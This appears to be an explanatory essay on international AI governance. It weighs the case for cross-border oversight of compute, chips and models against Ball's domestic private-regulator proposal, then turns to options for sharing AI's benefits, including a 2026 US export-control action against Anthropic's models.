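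A developer can rent chips in another country over the internet and release a model that does harm in a third. Strict checks in one country are unusually easy to avoid, because the developer can rent elsewhere without moving any staff. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Most governments therefore have few large providers to supervise and depend on other governments' checks. A provider with data centres in many countries would also find one set of reporting rules easier to follow than dozens.

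Heim, who co-authored the framework and so is not an independent source, agrees that internationalisation is key to making this oversight work. Heim also warns of a conflict between reducing risk and protecting customers' privacy and trade secrets. International cooperation could worsen that conflict, because companies may not want foreign governments to see what they are training.

For chip distribution, the same factors conflict. Chips that reach a reckless developer can create risks abroad, and buyers can get around one country's controls by smuggling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American controls grew as a result. In 2022, they barred China from buying a narrow range of products. By January 2025, the Biden administration had drawn up rules for large data centres, advanced chips and frontier models around the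 world. This suggests exporting countries would gain from working together.

But the countries that control the supply of chips gain power from it. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports that governments have begun to see AI chips as a geostrategic resource. They therefore have little reason to let others help decide who gets them. Interoperability also matters less for chips, because a chip works the same way whichever government approved its sale. A mixed result is therefore plausible, even though chips are essential to advanced AI.

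The results are judgements by Dennis and colleagues. Another group could weigh the factors differently, because there is no common unit for comparing the harm from regulatory arbitrage with the convenience of matching standards. The factors also overlap. Arbitrage does the most damage when the resulting harm crosses borders, so the framework could count one problem twice. The framework still helps locate disagreements, because someone who rejects the result for chips has to explain which factor was judged wrongly.

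States also have to weigh the benefits of international coordination against its drawbacks. Bengio notes that it limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can involve long negotiations between countries with different values. Common rules may also be harder to adapt to local institutions.

### The case for domestic rules first

Ball argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for global oversight of advanced AI, but Ball sees no current path to it because the United States and China are rivals and international institutions are weakening. Ball also objects on principle that each country has the right to decide how it uses AI, short of catastrophic harm. Enforcing even that limit might require worldwide surveillance.

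Ball instead proposes private regulators under public supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

Private regulators that compete for customers might become too lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball hopes other countries could later adopt the American system, and expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do.

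The framework partly answers this argument, since it does not call for a world regulator and finds a weaker case for cooperation in four of its nine areas. It also points to problems that a domestic scheme would leave unsolved. Ball's safeguard works only among regulators licensed by the same government. It would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a dangerous model, and protection from American lawsuits means little to a company that does not expect any. Ball also wants rules that other countries can adopt, which is an argument for interoperability. Agreeing on how to test models would be easier before each country has built its own system.

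Ball's objection is stronger on politics. The four factors explain why states would gain from cooperation, but not whether they will cooperate. Leicht is more pessimistic than Ball. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that no large AI power has a real incentive to propose terms the others could accept. Leicht would instead focus on improving how countries respond once transformative AI is in use. The American vote against the UN Scientific Panel is consistent with Leicht's argument about incentives.

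If a shared interest in safety is not enough, supporters of international rules could also offer a share of AI's benefits. Dennis examined this possibility in her next major report.

### Why countries might share AI's benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a GovAI report, sets out why and how countries could widen access to the gains from AI. Dennis, Manning and Clare were the primary authors, and the five others included Katya Klinova of the United Nations and Heim.

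Supporters of benefit sharing have different aims, one of which is economic growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and on current trends the number would fall only to 590 million by 2030. AI could raise productivity and improve healthcare, education and farming, but people need computers and reliable internet access to use it. Economists disagree about how large the gains will be, and some analyses suggest that rich countries will gain more or gain sooner.

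Others care about technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop its own AI and influence where the technology goes. According to the Paris Peace Forum, countries without it can either adopt foreign systems and risk dependence and coercion, or fall behind economically and militarily.

Leading AI states may also share benefits for geopolitical reasons, such as to win markets and allies or to persuade other countries to adopt safety standards. Sharing defensive tools, such as systems that detect new pandemics, could make everyone safer. A promise to share the gains might make losing an AI race seem less bad, so that competitors take fewer risks to win.

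These motives can conflict. For instance, officials in the Trump administration have favoured spreading American AI to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. A country that wants technological independence might see that policy as a threat.

### What they could share

The report divides the options into development resources, access to finished systems and money. A shorter summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis, published under the same title, gives examples and compares their strengths:

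| What to share | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Several states pay for a shared pool of computing power, much as they fund particle physics at CERN | Helps more countries to build their own AI | Could spread dangerous capabilities and slow progress at the frontier |
| Access to AI systems | Companies charge lower prices in poorer countries | May be easier to arrange | Needs safeguards against misuse |
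| Financial proceeds | An "AI Growth Bond" buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally | Lets recipients decide how to use the money | Is hard to set up and may give recipients no part in developing AI |

The best option depends on the motive for sharing. Dividends could help a poor country pay for schools or clinics, but they would not give it much influence over AI. A shared computing centre might give it that influence but provide little money for public services. Clare and colleagues therefore expect a full programme to combine several methods, with different governments and companies leading different parts.

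The 2023 UN paper advised against spreading development resources for frontier systems. The 2025 report includes these resources and treats spreading them as a serious option, while keeping the warning about security.

### Five obstacles and an American test

Benefit sharing might be unnecessary, because people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times and the price of using advanced models was falling quickly. Benefit sharing could also be impractical, because companies may not want to give up profits and states may not want to give away valuable technology.

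Wider access could also increase some risks. More people might be able to use AI for surveillance or to develop biological weapons, and more developers might join a race that makes all of them less careful. Leading states' strategic aims could limit what they are willing to share and with whom. A country that depends on foreign AI also gives its supplier a way to coerce it.

A useful test of the obstacle posed by strategic aims came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (in the legal publication Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

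Dennis and colleagues used advanced chips as their example when they discussed export controls in 2025. The June action applied to finished models, so it shows that a government can disrupt the sharing of access to AI as well as the sharing of resources for developing it. Lower prices for poorer countries would not have helped while the models were unavailable.

The case also weakens the argument that markets make benefit sharing unnecessary. The report lists Anthropic's Claude among the systems already available in most countries, but a company can sell its models abroad only while its government allows it. Open models are less exposed because users can keep running copies they have downloaded.

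The episode is weaker evidence about why states restrict access. It showed that the United States could cut off access, but not that it would do so to coerce a poorer state. Export controls can serve safety as well as national rivalry, and the government acted against an American company, not a particular recipient country.

### Where to start

Dennis and colleagues think governments and donors can act before resolving all these problems. They recommend starting with low-risk options, such as funding basic digital infrastructure and AI applications that support the UN's development goals. Better internet access would be useful even if a country later lost access to the most advanced models.

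More ambitious schemes need further discussion with the countries they are meant to help. The report suggests a dedicated forum for this, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was then being planned. It also recommends giving low- and middle-income countries a say in AI governance more generally, because benefit sharing is closely tied to decisions about risk.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

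*International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's outline of its research, includes sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks among its main themes. Dennis's two papers suggest how sharing benefits could help reduce risks. A country that adopted agreed safety rules could receive cheaper access to advanced models or computing power, and keep that access only while it followed the rules. This would give even a government that worried little about AI's risks a reason to adopt them.

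This could help with several problems in the 2024 framework. A country that attracted developers with loose rules would have something to lose, which would discourage regulatory arbitrage. Training and technical support could help governments that lack the capacity to apply the rules. Countries that received access on the same terms would be more likely to adopt compatible standards.

Cloud computing suits such an agreement better than shipments of chips, because a provider can check who is using its service and cut off access if necessary. Effective oversight of compute providers could therefore make sharing computing power safer. Under the framework, this oversight is also one of the areas where cooperation has strong benefits.

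Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed a system that relied more on penalties. It would certify jurisdictions that met international standards for AI regulation, and states could restrict exports of specialised AI hardware to those without a certificate. Benefit sharing would add a reward for countries that joined, which might make the rules seem less like an imposition by powerful states. Trager and Reuel later co-wrote the internationalisation paper with Dennis.

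The reward would work best on countries without advanced AI. The United States and China, whose cooperation matters most, already have the technology. They might share it to gain support for their preferred rules, but each could then form its own group of countries with different standards, which would reduce interoperability.

An offer valuable enough to change a government's safety policy could also give the supplier influence over that government's other policies. Since June 2026, governments have also had reason to ask whether to accept lasting obligations in return for access that Washington can suspend. Guarantees about when a supplier may cut off access would help. Giving the recipient control of some computing power would also help, but it would make it harder for the supplier to withdraw the benefit if the recipient broke the rules.
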